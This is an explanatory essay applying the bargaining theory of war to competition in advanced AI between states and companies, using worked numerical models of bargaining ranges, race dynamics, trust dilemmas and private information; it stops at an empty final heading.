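# Bargaining theories of war and the prospects for negotiated limits on AI races

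## Why rational rivals should prefer a deal to a war

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two rivals want the same thing, and each could try to take it by force but would also accept some division of it if the terms were good enough. The approach goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) used game theory to analyse conflicts as bargaining problems. The political scientist James Fearon posed the theory's central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

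War destroys lives, money and often part of the thing in dispute. When it ends, the two sides hold some new division of the stake. Both would have done better to agree on that division at the start and keep what the fighting destroyed. Economists call such an outcome inefficient *ex post*, meaning after the event. The term applies even when the winner gains from the war overall, because the winner still loses something by fighting. Both sides know beforehand that war will bring losses, which raises the question of why they don't settle.

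Wars may happen because leaders are irrational, or because they keep the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thinks both happen, but sets them aside to see whether war can occur without them. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005) defends that choice in *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes. He argues that war is hardest to explain between rational actors, and that if even they can end up fighting, no amount of goodwill or mutual understanding will remove the danger.

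### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute how to split a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both positive and in the same units as the stake.

A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, which is p − a. B's is 1 − p − b. Now suppose a settlement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the settlement if x is larger than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + b. So any share for A that satisfies

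p − a < x < p + b

beats war for both sides. This interval is the bargaining range: the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, exactly the amount that a war would burn (unless the interval runs past 0 or 1, where the shares run out). Since both costs are positive, the range is never empty.

Suppose A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. A then expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3, which adds up to 0.8 because the costs of war take up the other 0.2. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any deal that gives A less than 0.7. If A's share is x = 0.6, each side is 0.1 better off than it would be at war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of this literature, points out that dividing the stake in proportion to military strength always works in this way, because each side gets what it could expect to win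 by force without bearing the costs of fighting.

The deal need not be fair. An even split is at the edge of the range, where A is indifferent between signing and fighting. If A's chance of victory rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, and A would fight rather than accept an even split. But the range is as wide as before, so in this model relative strength affects what each side gets, not whether they fight.

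Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. Suppose the stake becomes ten times as valuable while the physical damage of a war stays the same. Each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the range of deals both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal still exists, but the two sides have very little room for error in finding it.

### What the result depends on

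Fearon's proof rests on three assumptions. He thinks none of them especially strong, though each can fail.

One is that a true probability of victory exists and that both sides know this, even if neither knows the number. Trouble starts when their estimates conflict. Let A put its own chance of winning at p and let B put its own chance at r. A then demands at least p − a and B at least r − b, and no split can satisfy both once p + r exceeds 1 + a + b. With costs of 0.1 each, the two estimates have to add up to more than 1.2. If A thinks its chance is 0.8 and B thinks its own is 0.7, A wants at least 0.7 of the stake, B wants at least 0.6, and the range has vanished from view. It has not vanished in fact, since the two estimates cannot both be right, and rational leaders should realise that. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational people with the same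 information reach the same estimate. On that view a disagreement about strength means that somebody knows something the other side does not. (Military analysts may also differ simply because war is complicated. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but counts it as a limit on rationality.)

The model also assumes that neither side loves risk, meaning that each likes a sure half of the stake at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. If the sides dislike risk, the range of deals that both prefer to war widens. For example, if a share x is worth √x to its holder, so that the first portions add the most value, the range in the worked case runs from 0.25 to about 0.91. Such deals would exist even if war had no costs. If the sides like risk, the range narrows and can disappear. If a share is worth x², so that the last portions add the most value, A needs about 0.71 of the stake and B about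 0.55, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

Finally, the stake has to be divisible. If A can have only all of it or none, the worked case has no peaceful solution, because neither 0 nor 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7. B would give up the whole stake without a fight only if its cost of fighting exceeded its 0.4 chance of winning. Slantchev gives a less extreme example. Two states dispute a territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion, so A expects $4.5 billion from fighting and B expects $2.5 billion. But a single oil well accounts for $8 billion of the value and a river for the other $2 billion, so whichever side gets only the river would rather fight. In principle, the two can solve this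 with a side payment, which is something of value given on another matter to make up for an unequal division. If A takes the oil, B takes the river, and A pays B $1 billion, A ends up with $7 billion and B with $3 billion, more than either expects from fighting.

All three assumptions rely on the simplification that each side is a single actor with a single set of costs. Suppose A's leader bears none of the cost of war. Then a = 0, which still leaves a narrower range, from 0.6 to 0.7. If the leader instead profits from war by an amount worth 0.2 of the stake, A will accept nothing below 0.8, and the range disappears. War may then be rational for the leader who orders it, and it is not a puzzle in Fearon's sense.

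### Why the usual answers fall short

Many scholars of international relations trace war to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. As Kenneth Waltz put it in 1959, war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it. Fearon accepts that anarchy makes force possible, but argues that a destructive option does not become attractive merely because nobody forbids it. To explain war by anarchy, scholars have to show how the lack of an enforcer makes a particular bargain impossible, and the standard argument does not show this.

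Expected gain does not explain war either, because two states can each expect to win more than they spend and still both do better by settling. In Slantchev's territorial dispute, the territory is worth $10 billion, and the two states expect to profit from war by $4.5 billion and $2.5 billion. A settlement could pay each state its full war profit and still leave $3 billion to share. War would be rational only if it beat every available settlement for both sides at once, which it cannot do under the assumptions above.

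Miscalculation comes closer to explaining war. Historians have attributed many wars to one government guessing wrongly about another's strength or willingness to fight. Fearon accepts that governments make these mistakes but asks why diplomacy does not correct them. German leaders in 1914, for example, could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and a truthful answer might have spared all of them an enormous loss. Since both sides could correct their ignorance by talking, and both have reason to, ignorance does not explain a war without an account of why talking fails.

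### Three explanations that could work

Fearon's first candidate explanation for war is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, which the other cannot observe, and a reason to misrepresent it. Resolve is how much loss and risk a side will accept rather than give way. Both sides want to avoid a war, but each also wants the better end of the bargaining range. A weak side therefore gains by claiming to be strong, while a strong side may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. As a result, each side discounts what the other tells it. A side that demands more based on a guess then runs a real risk of war, and may do so knowingly.

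A commitment problem can defeat a deal even when neither side hides anything. Both sides want the deal now, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and under anarchy no higher authority can stop it from doing so. This problem can lead to two kinds of war. A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rising side would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but the declining side has no reason to believe the promise. In 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard treatment of such shifts in power. A preemptive war is an attack meant to forestall one believed to be imminent. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers with no sheriff in town, each of whom prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, no peaceful division can hold.

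Issue indivisibility is the claim that the stake cannot be divided, so no compromise exists. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it often applies. States usually quarrel over several matters at once, which gives them something to trade, and they have bought territory outright, as the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. He notes that they could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts without a war. Baliga and Sjöström take indivisibility more seriously, citing work on sacred sites, where each side may accept nothing short of complete victory. They also cite Powell's observation that a coin toss does not settle a dispute if the loser can refuse to honour the result, though that is a commitment problem rather than a property of the stake.

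### Rivals in artificial intelligence

Several writers have applied this reasoning to competition in artificial intelligence. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, for example, applies Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence. People use some of the debate's key terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), which also requires the ability to self-improve. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the wording of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

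A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. There is serious doubt that AI could ever provide one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Fearon argues, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Patell and Guest add that a government might act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible to achieve.

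Among states, the main rivals are the United States and China. In their report on an October 2025 conference, Henry and Shattuck write that the United States leads in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment, while China leads in putting existing systems to use. Participants also complained that the "AGI race" has no clear timeline, measure or account of what victory would be. This matters for bargaining theory because its model starts from a stake that both sides can recognise.

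The other rivals are a handful of companies. Patell and Guest acknowledge that in the United States, companies have more of the drive and ability to build such systems than the government does. They add that the government might become more closely tied to the companies in future, or buy what they build. The Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Foreign governments may see little distinction between the companies and the state anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

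Bargaining theory bears on two questions about this competition. The first is whether the rivals could strike a deal that leaves both better off than racing, and whether they would keep it. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than one would if rivals were bound to slow down too. The second is whether AI could shift power so quickly that a state would rationally start a war to stop a rival from gaining the advantage first. The two answers can differ, because a race can be very wasteful and endanger everyone in it without giving any government a reason to attack.

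## Whether a race between AI developers leaves room for a deal

Fearon's argument is about war, so applying it to a race to build advanced AI requires deciding what racing corresponds to. There are three possible comparisons, and each supports a different claim. Racing could correspond to war itself, the wasteful outcome that a deal would avoid. It could correspond to arming, which uses up rivals' resources while they stay at peace. Or it could be a cause of war in the ordinary sense.

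### Racing as war, as arming and as a cause of war

The comparison with war fits the claim that both rivals would do better to slow down together. Developers who race spend more and accept more danger than they would like in order to settle who gets what they are competing for. Like states at war, they could have agreed to divide it at the start and avoided the waste.

But racing also creates value, unlike war in the bargaining model, which only destroys it. A company can sell what it builds during the race, and what its researchers learn stays valuable whoever wins. Losing a race may also be less final than losing a war. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that the country that comes second still benefits, because it can adopt AGI once the other has developed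 it. If the gains from racing exceed what the racers spend on it, a deal can benefit them only by reducing the danger.

The comparison with arming fits the claim that competition makes peace expensive. The standard model of war assumes that peace costs nothing. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) points out that states at peace also pay to protect what they have, and argues that war follows if peace costs more than war. In the earlier example, A expects 0.5 of the stake from war and B expects 0.3. If each side has to spend 0.12 on arms to protect its share in peacetime, A needs a share of at least 0.62 and B at least 0.42. Those shares add up to 1.04, more than the whole stake, so no peaceful division satisfies both sides, even though neither has hidden anything and neither is growing stronger.

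Coe credits Robert Powell with earlier models, published in 1993 and 1999, in which the costs of arming might cause war. Coe's contribution is to apply the idea to real cases. He argues that the United States and Iraq went to war in 2003 because maintaining the balance of power between them had become so costly.

An arms race needs explaining as much as a war does, since both sides could save money by agreeing not to arm. Coe attributes both to private information and commitment problems. He treats arms races and wars as partial substitutes, and thinks rivals who cannot bargain successfully choose whichever is cheaper. On this view, an AI race would be a sign that bargaining had already failed, for the same reasons that it fails before a war.

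In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack, but they also help a state get its way in other disputes. The two states can agree to arm less, but not so much less that one of them would do better to attack, a limit Fearon calls the "war constraint." Spending on deterrence also makes peace less valuable to a state, so its rival has to spend more to deter it. By the same reasoning, if AI development brings military power, two states could slow it only to a pace at which neither had reason to attack.

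Finally, racing may cause an actual war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a country that races to AGI: a rival might overtake it, the race might trigger a war, and people might lose control of the systems they build. Racing might trigger a war partly because it speeds up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear powers losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. Like the danger of accidents, the danger of war makes racing less attractive compared with a deal.

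### A bargaining range for a race

The bargaining model of war can describe a race with only a few changes. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not a published result.

A and B again dispute a stake worth 1, which now represents the benefits of being first to build advanced AI. If they race, a disaster, such as a war or an AI system that escapes human control, occurs with probability r. A disaster destroys the stake, and each side loses a further L. Otherwise, A wins the stake with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Racing also costs each side k, net of any earnings. Under a deal, A gets a share x of the stake and B gets the rest. The probability of disaster falls to s, which is still above zero because careful developers can fail too.

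A expects (1 − r)p − rL − k from racing and (1 − s)x − sL from the deal. B's results have the same form, with 1 − p in place of p and 1 − x in place of x. Adding the two sides together, racing yields 1 − r − 2rL − 2k and the deal yields 1 − s − 2sL. The difference is the joint gain from a deal:

(r − s)(1 + 2L) + 2k

The first term is the reduction in danger multiplied by everything a disaster would destroy, which is the stake plus L for each side. The second is the cost of racing that both sides save. A's chance of winning appears in neither term, so relative strength does not affect whether a deal exists, just as in the war model.

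Let p = 0.6, r = 0.2, s = 0.05, L = 1 and k = 0.05. Then A expects 0.23 from racing and B expects 0.07, for a total of 0.30. A deal is worth 0.85 to the two of them together, which is 0.55 more than racing. A accepts any share above about 0.30, half its 0.6 chance of winning the race, because racing puts so much of what it could win at risk. B accepts any deal that leaves A with a share below about 0.87.

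The gain depends on r − s, the danger that a deal would remove, rather than on r itself. Someone can therefore believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous but see little point in a deal, if they think building it slowly is just as dangerous. If r and s are both 0.2, a deal saves only the cost of racing, and the range shrinks to between about 0.54 and 0.66. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results also depend on the assumption that speed increases risk.

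A greater fear of disaster widens the range but weakens the bargaining position of the side that feels it. If L for A rises above about 2.9, A would rather let B have the entire stake than race for it, provided B then develops the technology carefully.

Coe's reasoning about costly peace implies that A and B could together gain from a war if they cannot reach a deal and the war would end the race and leave the winner free to proceed with care. On these numbers, they would gain from any war in which their combined losses were less than 0.55 of the stake. A nuclear war would surely cause greater losses. Still, a very dangerous race weakens one reason for staying at peace, which is that peace is supposed to involve only small losses.

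### What could close the range

The table shows how the range changes with what the two sides believe about the danger and with what they earn from racing. All other numbers are as above.

| Case | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B lets A have | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the danger, racing costs each side 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Both see the danger, racing earns each side 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.77 | Yes |
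| Neither sees a danger, racing costs each side 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Neither sees a danger, racing earns each side 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | No |
| Only B sees no danger, racing costs each side 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Only B sees no danger, racing earns each side 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Yes |

The bargaining range disappears when both sides think racing is safe and both make money from it. Profit alone does not eliminate the range here, because if both sides see the danger, each would have to earn more than 0.225 of the stake from racing for racing to be better than every deal. If both sides think racing is safe but it still costs them money, a deal would save them those costs. When the range disappears, neither side has a reason to look for a deal, even if they are wrong about the danger and a deal would have left them better off.

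If only B disbelieves in the danger, B insists on at least 0.35 of the stake instead of about 0.13. A can still accept this, so a range of about 0.30 to 0.65 remains. In effect, A gives B a larger share to avoid a disaster that B does not expect. B therefore has a reason to play down the danger even if it is privately worried. Private information can also keep rivals who both expect to win from finding the range. Some public statements leave out the possibility of a disaster in which everyone loses. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

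Leaders may also gain from racing without bearing its risks, which is a much more serious obstacle to a deal if both sides have such leaders. Suppose each leader ignores the possibility of disaster, because other people would suffer from it, and gains an amount g in wealth, prestige or power from racing. A's leader then demands 0.55 + g, and B's leader demands 0.35 + g, so no split satisfies both once g exceeds 0.05. If only A's leader is in this position, B will still concede up to 0.87, so g must exceed about 0.32 to rule out a deal.

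These private gains could be very large. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. They present this as a reason for a democracy not to race, but someone who expects to be one of those few might see it as a reason to go faster. However, leaders would not escape a disaster that killed everyone. Private gains matter most if leaders doubt that such a disaster could happen, or if their wealth and office would protect them from the likely disasters.

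Another obstacle is a third developer, C, which might overtake both A and B while they hold back. Suppose C has a probability t of doing so under the deal and no chance if A and B race. If C gets ahead, A and B lose the stake and still face a 0.2 risk of disaster from C's haste. The deal survives until t reaches 0.44 if A and B both see the danger, but only until t reaches 0.1 if neither does. Rivals who fear the technology can therefore tolerate more outside competition than rivals who only want to save money.

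How high t would be depends on who is negotiating. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states, namely the United States and possibly China, could build superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement between those two would leave far fewer outsiders capable of overtaking them than an agreement between two companies in one country. One remedy is to include C in the deal, but the negotiators would then have another party to satisfy and monitor.

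### How competition erodes caution

If a bargaining range exists, both sides would prefer some deal to the race. This does not establish what each side would do without a deal, or whether they would keep to one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of what each side would do without a deal. Abraham and colleagues describe it as foundational.

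In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which chance sets between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

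Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e, because the rival would have taken the same precautions. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

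safety = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if this expression exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is one half. With five teams, it rises to 0.8. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, the danger disappears entirely.

The teams could also gain from an agreement. In the case with two teams and a disaster probability of one half, each team has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, an even chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but would always avoid disaster, so its expected payoff would be 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium in particularly dangerous situations, or could merge, but they do not model how such an agreement would work.

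Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. In one case, two teams have full enmity and μ = 2, so that skill counts for more. If neither team knows anything about skill, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own skill, the probability of disaster is one third. If each also knows the other's, the probability is about 0.42, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Openness might therefore do harm where no agreement exists, even though an agreement would need some openness. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

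### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether a deal would hold depends on what a side gains by racing while its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and wants to race only if it expects its rival to race.

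Abraham and colleagues show how the same race can be either game. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives V, and the other receives a smaller amount, W. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops below one half, to h. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

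Accelerating alone increases a country's expected prize by (0.5 − h)(V − W). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a trust dilemma if it is less than c. For example, if V = 10, W = 2 and h = 0.25, accelerating alone is worth 2 before accounting for the added risk.

| What a country expects if | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
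| it accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| it holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1, a country facing a cautious rival gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. Against a fast rival, it gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Each country therefore accelerates, and both end up with 5. With c = 3, a country facing a cautious rival gets 6 by holding back and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one to hold back.

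A deal would benefit both sides even in a prisoner's dilemma, though people sometimes take the term to mean that cooperation is pointless. In either column, both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration by exactly c, and any positive c makes a deal worthwhile for both. But in a prisoner's dilemma, neither country has a reason to keep the deal after signing it. This is a commitment problem, and the remedy is to change what a side gets by cheating, for example through penalties. In a trust dilemma, assurance that the other side is complying would be enough.

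This result depends partly on a simplification in the model. A single country that accelerates creates the full danger, c, so the other adds none by following, and racing is always the best response to racing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change. If the second country to race added enough danger of its own, it would do better to hold back even after the first had accelerated. But each country would then want to be the one that accelerated while the other held back.

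Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state would prefer mutual restraint even to being the only one racing. Like advocates of an American race, they assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, though they do not defend these assumptions. If the advantage is decisive, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Capabilities would have to jump very quickly to bring such an advantage, since otherwise other states would keep up, and a quick jump is the hardest to control.

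In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification, or checking that a party keeps an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

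That conclusion is sensitive to the numbers, and a trust dilemma may require either very little trust or a great deal. In the c = 3 example above, a country needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman's own example of how a race could start requires more. In it, the United States believes that its superintelligence would escape control with a probability of 10 per cent, and that China will build one with a probability of 20 per cent if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. For restraint to look safer, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would also hold back.

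The argument also assumes that states want only to be safe. Katzke and Futerman themselves cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that values superiority for its own sake gains more from racing while its rival holds back than Katzke and Futerman assume. If the extra gain is large enough, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

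If the race is a trust dilemma, one side's beliefs about the other can start it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. If the United States sprinted because it believed the opposite, it could bring about the Chinese effort it meant to beat. Such beliefs would matter less in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would race even if it knew its rival was cautious.

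How the two sides divide the stake also affects whether they would keep a deal. In the illustration with a bargaining range of 0.30 to 0.87, suppose that a side racing alone wins nine times out of ten and runs the same 0.2 risk of disaster. Its expected payoff is then 0.47. To match this, a deal would have to give each side a share of about 0.55, but the two shares would then add up to more than the whole stake. Every split within the range therefore leaves at least one side with a reason to cheat. If L doubles to 2, racing alone is worth only 0.27, and a share of about 0.39 is enough to deter it. Any split that gives A between 0.39 and 0.61 then removes the temptation for both sides. A would accept less than 0.39 to avoid a race, and B would concede more than 0.61, but a deal on such terms would need enforcement as well as trust.

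### Repeated choices and the money made along the way

Governments and companies revise their pace of AI development every year, which allows them to punish a rival that breaks its word. Patient players can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated with no known end, because a player who cheats today loses the other side's cooperation later. AGI complicates this because whoever builds it may end the game before any punishment takes effect.

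Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, the countries collect returns each round from their progress so far. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The longer AGI is likely to take, the more these returns matter and the less a country gains from a one-round head start.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, the countries earn the same in each round whether both hold back or both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more. Abraham and colleagues' condition for cooperation then holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one third. Above that level, the incentive to win at once outweighs the threat of punishment. An agreement that could last while AGI looked distant might therefore collapse once AGI looked close, even if nobody's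 aims had changed.

The income countries earn before AGI arrives matters just as much. If mutual acceleration earns each country only 0.1 more per round than mutual restraint, the threat of punishment fails however likely AGI is to arrive, because a return to racing now brings steady income. Both countries would still be better off with restraint unless AGI was a long way off, so revenue from racing can undermine a deal that would benefit them both. An agreement that let developers keep selling and improving low-risk products would be easier to sustain than one that cut off their income.

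Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds, in turn, destabilising "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In Abraham and colleagues' model, an increase in c also creates conditions for cooperation.

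## Private information about capability and resolve

Two rivals can both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach one, because neither knows what the other would accept. A developer knows roughly how good its unreleased systems are and how much danger it would put up with to win, while its rival has to guess. But wrong guesses alone don't explain why a negotiation fails, since the two sides could tell each other the truth before bargaining.

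### Why a rival's word is not enough

A weak side gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves a version of this, in which B can announce anything at no cost before A makes a demand. A's demand will be the same whatever B announces (unless A chooses among demands at random), and the risk of war doesn't change.

His main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but a bluffing Russia would have sent the same warning. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what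 it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

A message is more convincing if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples of these costly signals include building weapons, mobilising troops and making threats that would lose a leader support at home if they proved empty. But a costly signal can bring on the war it was meant to prevent, because the surest way for a state to show that it is willing to fight is to run a real risk of war.

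### The gamble of a single offer

Suppose A makes B one offer, which B can accept or answer with war. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the stake. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. A weak B therefore expects 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, and a strong B expects 0.5.

If A offers 0.5, either kind of B accepts, and A keeps 0.5 for certain. If A offers only 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B refuses, and A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war that follows. Let w be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is weak. The low offer is then worth

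0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

to A, which is more than 0.5 once w exceeds 0.4. Political scientists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, it makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war to raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.55. If war comes, A regrets the low offer, because a strong B would have settled for 0.5, which would have left A with 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting. But A made no mistake, given what it knew.

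A is more careful when war costs more. If war costs each side 0.3, A takes the gamble only if w exceeds two thirds. If war costs each side 0.01, A takes it whenever w exceeds about 0.06.

The same gamble arises when the two sides agree about their strength but A is unsure of B's resolve. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.5 and that war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B 0.1 if it is resolute and 0.3 if it is not, so the least B will accept is 0.4 if it is resolute and 0.2 if it is not. A offers 0.2 if it thinks B is more likely than not to be irresolute. Fearon uses this kind of case against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

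Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, find that publicly promising not to accept less than a certain share is a poor way for B to prove its resolve when the two sides can divide the stake. A less resolute leader would copy any moderate promise to get a better offer. A resolute leader therefore has to promise to hold out for so large a share that no deal is acceptable to both sides, and war follows even though A now knows that B is resolute.

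A moderate promise can still prevent war, even though it doesn't reveal which kind of B is making it. Suppose that in the first example both kinds of B make the same promise, which raises the least a weak B can accept from 0.2 to 0.35. If a weak B accepts A's low offer, A now keeps 0.65 instead of 0.8, so the low offer is worth the risk of war only if w exceeds about 0.57. For any w between 0.4 and 0.57, A would have taken that risk without the promise but now makes the safe offer, which both kinds accept. Similarly, a government that publicly vowed to lead the world in AI might get better terms from a rival without revealing anything about its real resolve.

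### When both sides expect to win

Mutual optimism means that both sides overrate their chances of winning, or at least that their estimates cannot both be right. In the earlier example, A put its chance at 0.8 and B put its chance at 0.7. If fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by only 0.05, A demands at least 0.75 and B at least 0.65. Together they demand at least 1.4, but the stake is only 1.

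Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at one half if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon thinks the Japanese might have shared this knowledge if it would have led Russia to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing Japan's war plan would have reduced its chance of winning.

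Two sides could resolve a disagreement caused by secrets like these by sharing their files. They might still disagree if the cause was emotion, such as a nationalist belief in the courage of their own soldiers, or if their analysts interpreted the same evidence differently.

Disclosure may not resolve disagreements about how fast AI will progress. In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts describe slightly different things, but it is hard to think of a secret that would explain the gap between them. Two governments whose advisers disagreed this much could inspect each other's laboratories and still disagree about who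 was ahead.

Optimism about winning is less likely to prevent a deal if both sides fear the race itself. In the earlier illustration of an AI race, A and B would also demand 0.75 and 0.65 if racing costs each side 0.05 and neither sees any danger. If both instead see the danger assumed in that illustration but are just as optimistic about winning, A demands about 0.46 and B about 0.38, which leaves room for a deal. The bargaining range would disappear only if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 1.69 or more.

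### What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

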